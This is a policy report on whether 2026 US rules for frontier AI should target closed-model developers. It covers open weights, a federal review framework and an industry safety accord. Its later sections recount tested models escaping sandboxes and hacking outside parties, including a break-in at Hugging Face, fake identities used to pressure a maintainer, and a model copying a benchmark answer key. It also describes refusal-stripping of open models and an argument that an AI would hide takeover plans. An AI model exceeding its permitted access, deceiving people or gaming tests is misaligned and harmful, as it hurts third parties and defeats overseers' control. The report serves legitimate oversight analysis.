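# Whether US regulation of frontier AI should focus on closed-source developers' loss-of-control and cyber risks

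## Open and closed models, and the two risks at issue

Companies that build artificial intelligence release their models in two main ways. They keep closed models on their own servers and sell access to them, and they publish open models for anyone to download, run and change. US lawmakers and officials are now deciding what to require of developers of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Part of the dispute is whether those requirements should depend on how a model is released. In August 2026 the White House chose to cover only closed models in its voluntary testing framework, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People who defend this kind of distinction usually argue that two dangers, AI acting outside its developer's control and AI-enabled hacking, arise first inside a few large companies that keep their models closed.

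### What publishing the weights changes

The core of an AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly using huge quantities of text and other data. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, but running the finished model takes far less, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it without asking permission. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some published models need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device.

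An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for download. The term is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases described as open include the weights but leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can still repurpose it, so the paper treats access to weights as what matters most for regulation. A closed model, which the press often calls "closed-source", is one whose weights the developer keeps, so others can use it only through the developer's or a partner's service.

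People who download a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to browsers and other tools, or remove its safeguards. Some of a closed model's protections against misuse (filters, monitoring, account checks) run on the developer's servers and do not come with a download. The refusals that the developer trained into the model do come with it, but users can train them away, in some cases within minutes, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recounts that hundreds of "abliterated" versions, copies with the refusals removed, appeared after OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking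 changes that standard tests often miss.

No developer can reverse the release of a model's weights. Microsoft's open letter of July 2026 in support of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that the original developer cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories also include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Licences are a weak substitute for control. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, notes that nobody can revoke an open-source licence once granted. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

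A closed developer controls access to its model and can refuse or close accounts. It can also monitor how customers use the model, update it or tighten a filter for every user at once, and withdraw it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that a developer gives up these powers when it releases a model's weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

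The contrast is only partial. The signatories of the open letter note that outsiders can breach or misuse closed models too, and MacCarthy adds that fine-tuning can strip safeguards from a closed model. Some control also remains after a developer publishes a model's weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms host open-weight models and sell access to them. A host can watch its customers and cut them off much as a closed developer can, but it cannot stop them from downloading the same weights and leaving the service. Until publication, the developer of an open-weight model is the only one holding the weights and has every power that a closed developer has.

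### Loss of control and cyber risk

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developer's or operator's intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. In a small example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got out of its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers whom MacCarthy cites. It did not break into anyone else's systems. People use the same term for the far more serious case that motivates the concern, a system so capable that no one can contain it.

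Cyber risk is harm from AI that finds and exploits software flaws, whether a person directs it or it acts on its own. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a test of the directed kind by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's staff used GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, to build a website that let an attacker copy files from the computer of anyone who merely visited it in Firefox. The model did what its operators wanted, which would have been dangerous if they had been criminals.

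The two risks overlap when an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) hacks a third party without instructions to do so, because the developer has lost control of the agent and the third party has suffered a cyberattack. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was internally testing unreleased models that it had made less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The models escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open models.

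The distinction matters for regulation because the remedies differ. Limiting criminal misuse depends on who can obtain a capable model and with which safeguards, whereas limiting attacks that an agent starts on its own depends on how well its operators contain and monitor it. The Hugging Face case also showed a use for open weights. When the company investigated the break-in, the closed Claude models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then made progress with a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts.

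### Who builds what in late 2026

The strongest models are closed and come from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which trail the best closed models by some months. France's Mistral also publishes weights, but the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, judges that it does not compete at the frontier. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80% of developers working with open tools choose Chinese ones, and that the Qwen family had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026.

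"Open" and "closed" describe a model release better than they describe an American AI company. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, yet it published gpt-oss and signed the open letter. Meta sells access to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, and in August 2026 was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. A closed-only rule, one that applies to closed models and exempts open-weight models of the same capability, could therefore cover Muse Spark 1.1 but not 1.2. Startups such as Reflection AI and Poolside also work on open weights, but the Manhattan Institute brief describes American open releases as voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan on. It adds that the leading laboratories do not open even their older models, partly for fear of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

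### Three versions of the position

The view that regulation should focus on closed developers comes in at least three versions, and their holders disagree about more than emphasis.

Full exemption leaves open-weight models out of the rule however capable they are. The Trump administration took this approach in its August framework. Under the framework, the government wants to review "covered frontier models" before release, and a model must be closed, as capable as the best models available and a possible danger to national security to count as one, Axios reported. Companies take part voluntarily, so open-weight developers are exempt from a request more than a requirement. Officials told industry representatives in early August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

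Some well-known defenders of open weights take a different view. The open letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" but does not call for an exemption from testing. Ramaswamy and Perault want government to target harmful uses of AI rather than its development, whether the tool is open or proprietary, which would lift much of the burden from closed developers too.

The case for regulating closed models first depends on open-weight models being less capable for now. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the pseudonymous writer danielms (2026) argues that the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until no one can contain them. According to danielms, current open-weight models are not intelligent enough for this and cannot work unattended for long enough, and outsiders who download them lack the computing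 power that AI research requires. The frontier laboratories have both the models and the computing power. danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, concludes that government should stop frontier AI development and need not ban open weights to do it. This is a much heavier demand than pre-release testing, and the same argument would apply to open-weight models if they reached the frontier.

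The blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral on open weights, comes close to this position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, but only for loss of control. He argues that people have to prepare for an AI takeover in advance, because an AI planning one would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminals who hack with open-weight models, he thinks, would do visible damage first, and governments would then react. He would therefore put political effort into loss of control and wait for the hacking problem to become visible, so his reasoning gives little support to a rule that covers both risks.

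The remaining version makes capability the trigger for scrutiny but limits that scrutiny to systems a developer still controls. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, takes this position most clearly in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). "Capability should trigger scrutiny," he writes, and government testing should concentrate on systems that can act because they have credentials, code execution and live network access, especially where a developer runs them and plans to offer early access at scale. He would keep the federal exemption for open weights but encourage open-weight developers to publish repeatable capability tests. He would also test high-risk deployments as they actually run, so a power company that put a downloaded model in charge of live equipment could still face a review.

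*Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 blog post on dri.es, applies a similar principle. It makes the model developer responsible for training and release, whoever builds the product responsible for permissions and deployment, and the user responsible for deliberate misuse. Holding developers responsible for release exposes a tension in Oktenli's version. An open-weight developer controls its running model until it publishes the weights, so a rule based on capability and control would, read literally, cover its internal testing and perhaps its decision to publish. Oktenli defends an exemption that covers neither.

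The main alternative to all these views is to apply one rule to both open and closed models. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei rejected a ban on open weights and called for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also wants the rules to cover both.

### The claims the position rests on

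Four separate claims have to hold for the closed-only position to succeed in full, and evidence for one does little to establish another.

1. The danger arises first, or mainly, inside closed developers. Each risk needs its own evidence here. For loss of control, much depends on internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work before or without public release. For hacking under human direction, it depends on which models attackers can get, and so on how quickly open-weight models catch up.
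2. Government can deal with the danger there. A closed developer has the means to obey an order to fix or withdraw a model. Whether officials would learn of a problem in time is another matter, given that the models that broke into Hugging Face had not yet reached the public.
3. Government cannot usefully regulate open-weight models. One half of this concerns testing: users alter a model after its release, and Oktenli expects a federal test of the original to be out of date within days. The other half concerns legal reach. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the federal framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). MacCarthy replies that American law can reach the websites and cloud companies that supply the weights, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks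 of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.
4. Exempting open-weight models costs less than covering them. The exemption leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, as Fortune (2026) observed, and it may reward a company for publishing weights to avoid review. Covering open models would burden small developers and could entrench the largest companies, an outcome that critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks call regulatory capture. Some firms that work with open weights fear the exemption itself, because customers may prefer closed products that appear to have government approval.

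The case for full exemption depends on all four claims being true and staying true as open-weight models improve. The closed-first version doesn't depend on the third claim, and depends on the fourth only while open models lag behind. Oktenli's version depends most on the third, because control over the running system determines who falls under his rule. The first and third claims also need not both be true. Open-weight models might prove both dangerous and hard to regulate, in which case an exemption would rest on the government's lack of means to regulate them, and the danger would remain.

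## The federal framework for closed models and the accord with six companies

The federal government has two voluntary arrangements for frontier AI, which differ in the developers they cover. The first, a review of models before release, grew out of a June 2026 executive order and covers only closed models, according to people familiar with what officials told companies in August. The second is an accord signed at the White House on September 29, in which six companies promise to control and audit their own models. Press accounts of the accord mention no distinction between open and closed releases. No statute requires companies to join either arrangement.

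### The June executive order

The review began with a worry about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. Trump had begun his term by trying to free AI from government constraints, but by early May his administration was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials abruptly postponed a first draft of the executive order in late May. The version Trump signed on June 2 was nearly identical, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

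Much of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence against cyberattacks. It directs agencies to secure their own networks and sets up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction applies whether the attacker used a closed model or a downloaded one.

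Section 3, which contains the review, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that level, after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers, the director of CISA and others. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of its standards institute. The order does not mention the department's body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

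The order tells officials to measure only cyber capability. Their benchmark need not cover whether a model follows its developer's intentions, whether the developer could stop it, or how staff use it before release. A model that hacks very well on request would meet the threshold even if it never misbehaves. A model that could automate much of AI research would not meet it if it were mediocre at hacking, even though danielms and others who want to regulate closed developers first worry most about the ability to automate research. The benchmark is still indirectly relevant to loss of control, because a model that can exploit software flaws has a better chance of breaking out of a test environment.

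The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order's terms, it works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early.

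One stated purpose of early access is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or utility that gets the model first can look for its own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Under the order, the 30 days run until the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners, and public release could come later. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

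Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use the section to create a licence, but agencies keep any powers they hold under other laws. The order's general provisions expressly preserve those powers.

The order does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. Its procedure would suit either kind because it takes place before any weights are published. The framework introduced the limit to closed models two months later.

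### The framework that officials showed companies in August

Officials went over the finished framework with companies in staff-level meetings on August 4. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with some smaller firms. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people who said the administration had decided not to publish the document. The White House declined to comment.

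Most of what the public knows about its contents therefore comes from anonymous sources. Several people briefed on the meetings described the definition of a covered model to Axios. Three people told POLITICO that open models were exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Fortune and the Daily Signal also had sources. The accounts agree about the exemption, so they are probably right about it, although some of the outlets may have spoken to the same people. None of the outlets published the text, so the exact wording of the definition remains uncertain.

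According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers only models that are closed, state of the art and a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define the last two terms. The order had a single test, a level of hacking ability that the NSA would measure. It is not public how the NSA's classified threshold fits with the three reported conditions.

The capability condition makes the exemption for open-weight models smaller than it sounds, at least for now. "State of the art" is a relative standard that rises as the best models improve, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it. If the term is read strictly, most open-weight models would fail the condition even without the exemption, because they still trail the closed ones. The exemption would then matter only once an open-weight model caught up. If the term also includes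 models near the frontier, the exemption already excludes Chinese releases such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Officials have not defined the term, so nobody outside the process can tell which reading applies.

According to Axios, the framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. The review takes place before release, so officials could extend it to unreleased open-weight models without changing that wording.

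In August, the Trump administration was already considering extending the framework to open models. Some attendees of the August 4 meeting felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work, according to sources cited in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Others told Mitchell that this was natural for a document meant to change as the technology develops.

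A definition based on how a model is released is hard to apply while the model is still in development. Officials have to rely on the developer's stated plans, which can change. A developer that said it would publish the weights and then kept the model closed could miss the review without breaking any rule, which is one reason critics worry about the incentives the exemption creates.

Under the reported procedure, models would be kept in high-security environments during a review of up to 30 days, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions.

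Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the line about employees to mean that a company's own staff would have limited use of the model while the government examined it. If this reading is correct, the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which matters a good deal for loss of control. But the restriction would come late, because a developer may use a model internally for months before it is nearly ready for launch. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The attack came more than two months later, and a review of finished models would not have covered that period.

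People who disagree about much else criticised the secrecy. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the document. Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the framework's unfinished state. National security is a stronger reason to withhold the benchmark than the definition of a covered model, since knowing that open-weight models are exempt does little to help an attacker.

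Because of the secrecy, open-weight developers cannot count on a review to reassure customers. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model.

### Why critics dispute the word "voluntary"

In June 2026, the same month as the executive order, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and the Commerce Department administers them for commercial products. Forlini reports that the controls effectively took both models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company made them available again.

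Companies began cooperating before the framework was ready. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on July 9, and on July 21 Google said it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The executive order didn't require either company to do this, but both had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company that expects the government to be able to withdraw its product has a strong reason to cooperate when asked.

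Critics on the right and the left have pointed to this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, puts "voluntary framework" in quotation marks and calls the use of export controls on Anthropic's models unprecedented.

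The export controls, however, rest on separate legal powers that the government would have even without the framework, and the order disclaims any licence. The government's action against one company does not establish that it would punish another for declining a review. OpenAI and Google may also have had ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as wanting good relations with a large customer or a second opinion on a risky product. Forlini raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary process leaves the administration without a clear way to enforce anything. Participation can fairly be described as voluntary in law, though companies have grounds to fear the consequences of refusing.

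How much the exemption helps open-weight developers depends on the disputed question of whether companies can freely decline the review. If they can, the exemption relieves open-weight developers of very little, but it relieves them of considerable pressure if refusal carries a real risk of losing access to the market.

The episode also shows that government can deal with dangers inside closed developers when officials already know about them. In this case, it acted after release. The models ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, so access could end and later resume with better security, which would not have been possible with published weights. This supports the view that closed developers are easier to regulate, but it is not evidence that they are more dangerous.

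### The accord of September 29

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the second arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, after a meeting at the White House. Some accounts call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now uses for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Trump posted the two-page text online, whereas the August framework is not public.

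The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developer's intentions) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
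2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

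The accord and the executive order address different dangers. The order's benchmark measures what a model could do to other people's computers, which is most useful for deciding who should have access to it. The accord focuses on whether the developer knows what its own model is doing and can correct it. Its first layer applies during training, months before the August framework would bring a model to the government's attention. Mascellino links the wording about unintended hacking to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed, in which models under test got into outside systems. The accord also covers cyber risk, but mainly as something for the company to monitor.

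The accord's commitments also apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, whether those models are open or closed. Two of the six signatories have large interests in open weights. Mitchell describes Nvidia as a top American developer of open-weight models, and Meta has both open and closed ones. Both accepted the same four layers as Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. This is some evidence that companies that publish weights would accept a common rule for internal controls, although a promise without penalties binds them much less than a law would.

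The layers fit closed models better than open-weight ones. Any developer can monitor a model during training, test it before release and hire an auditor, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor deployment on other people's machines. The accord can therefore cover little beyond the developer's own conduct for open-weight models.

The accord also does not cover every frontier developer, and it binds those that signed only weakly. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism "and police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation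 and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

The libertarian Cato Institute viewed the accord more favourably. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as "a start". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Legislators could build on written duties of this kind, but Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

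### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to lead the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

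The task force's first action responded to a small loss of control. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force then told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The June order had no such provision on incidents. By October, the administration's attention had expanded from attackers' possible use of models to include what models might do during their developers' own tests.

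The September accord gave no dates. On December 3 the task force met the six companies and settled some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out from a White House statement:

| Date | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
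| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are for setting up oversight and do little to define how good it has to be, and the last commitment is only an aim. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. That order could be useful if the auditors help shape the standards, but they would then be partly judging their own advice.

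The scope of the controls is also unsettled. They will monitor alignment "around critical areas" and keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The government and the companies had not fully defined the critical areas by December 3, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by Semafor. Until the companies publish their roadmaps, outsiders cannot tell whether those areas include internal deployment for AI research, the practice that most worries those who want to regulate closed laboratories first.

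### How things stand in December 2026

The administration chose to keep the framework private, so it is hard to establish whether the definition of a covered model still excludes open weights. Accounts of the definition date from the first week of August, when officials were already discussing an extension. As reported, neither the September accord nor the December deadlines change the definition. The closed-only definition is therefore the last one publicly described, but officials could have changed it since without disclosing it.

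The cases from June and July are still the clearest guide to how review works in practice. Officials dealt separately with each company over closed models that Anthropic had already launched and that OpenAI and Google were about to launch. Since August, developers with comparable models have been able to use the framework's procedure instead. It is not clear from public accounts how many have done so or what officials asked them to change.

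The two arrangements together produce an uneven map, in which the same company can fall under different expectations for different models:

| Developer and model | Review before release | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Invited, if officials judge the model a security risk | Signed |
| Closed models from Meta | Invited, if also state of the art and a security risk | Signed |
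| Open-weight models from Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI | Exempt, on the August definition | Signed |
| Open-weight models from US startups such as Reflection AI | Exempt, on the August definition | Not signed |
| Open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI | Exempt, on the August definition | Not signed |

The bottom two rows show where federal policy sets no expectations for a developer before release. This may be sensible for a startup well behind the frontier, but it leaves a gap for the strongest Chinese models. The accord could not easily close that gap, since it depends on company leaders coming to the White House to sign. Some members of Congress want to make federal oversight mandatory, and Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one such bill, wants a civilian agency to run it publicly. For now, the restriction to closed models is in an unpublished document that officials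 can change at will, and the government's commitments on loss of control are in an accord that does not use that restriction.

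## What the 2026 containment failures show

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed that AI models under test had acted against outside people or companies. All the models that they or reporters identified were closed. These cases are the most direct evidence for the claim that loss of control arises inside closed developers. One open-weight model, Kimi K3, also escaped a test environment that summer, but it did not attack anyone.

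All the failures happened during tests of computer security skills. In a typical test, an evaluator hides a piece of data, and the model has to exploit a software flaw to get it. Evaluators usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model this way, because they want to measure the most it can do. The closed models had been told to hack something, but they went on to attack targets that nobody had assigned.

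### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Both ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not connected them to these tests. It had designed the test environment to keep the models off the internet.

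Once online, the models looked for solutions to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the site's production servers between July 11 and July 13, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials and some private data, and used other people's accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that other agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

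Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security team received the decisive alert on July 19, eight days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, and connected it to the intrusion on July 20. OpenAI had missed earlier chances. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May, and on June 27 staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but saw no need to stop the run. The company later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

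Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with the public models and datasets on the company's site. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### The British, Anthropic and Meta tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had its own incident between July 25 and July 28. In 122 runs, it asked seven models to break into simulated networks. AISI deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters, so no model had to escape. In ten runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

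In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems, and staff ended every run within about an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but conceded that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided, because prevention depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier. Faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible within the rules, but in other runs the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to complete the task.

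During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. AISI researchers tested that explanation by replaying the moment before the attack in a simulation and adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model attacked in every sample, even after 16 such additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. An honest mistake about whether the targets were real is therefore unlikely to fully explain the attack.

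Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests. In each, the company had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The safeguards against hacking were off.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
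- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

Anthropic found the first three by searching old test records in July, and the January case only in August. It initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that description and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

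Meta disclosed its case on August 5. It had been measuring a model's hacking ability with Irregular, an outside testing company. A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company (quoted in Willison, 2026). SiliconANGLE cites a Reuters report that the model also altered that company's internal environment, and adds that it is unclear whether the model reached internal data. Meta did not name the model, but Mann identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter.

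Meta had not publicly confirmed that identification or given a fuller account of events inside the other company, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry. It is therefore unclear who noticed the attack or how quickly. In an August 7 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Blunt Rochester questioned Meta's containment, its real-time detection and its rules for authorising reduced guardrails during tests (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

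### Kimi K3's escape

According to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, the American start-up Frontier Security was evaluating Kimi K3's defensive skills in a sandbox from AISI. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model reached the internet, copied the benchmark's answer key from a public website and read the solution from it. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no direct harm.

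*Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Frontier Security blamed the model's missing guardrails, while AISI blamed how the tester had configured the sandbox. Both can be right, since a configuration error gave the model an opportunity and the model used it. The same is true of the Anthropic and Meta cases.

| Model and type | Who ran the test | Safeguards | Outside harm |
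|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | OpenAI | Reduced, filters off | Break-in at Hugging Face, with loss of credentials and private data |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | UK AISI | Filters off | Attempted attacks on real people; AISI found no resulting harm |
| Four Claude models (closed) | Anthropic, in tests built by an outside partner | Filters off | Break-ins at outside systems, with some records deleted |
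| Reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | Meta, with Irregular | Reduced, according to the senator's letter | Changes inside another company's systems |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Frontier Security | As published; the tester says guardrails were missing | None known |

### Whether loss of control is a closed-model problem

The last column of the table is the best evidence for the closed-only position. Every case that affected an outsider involved a closed model. The worst one mainly involved a research model that existed only inside OpenAI, so no rule about published weights could have prevented it. The cases show that a closed developer can lose control of a model it has not released, which is reason enough to examine internal research use.

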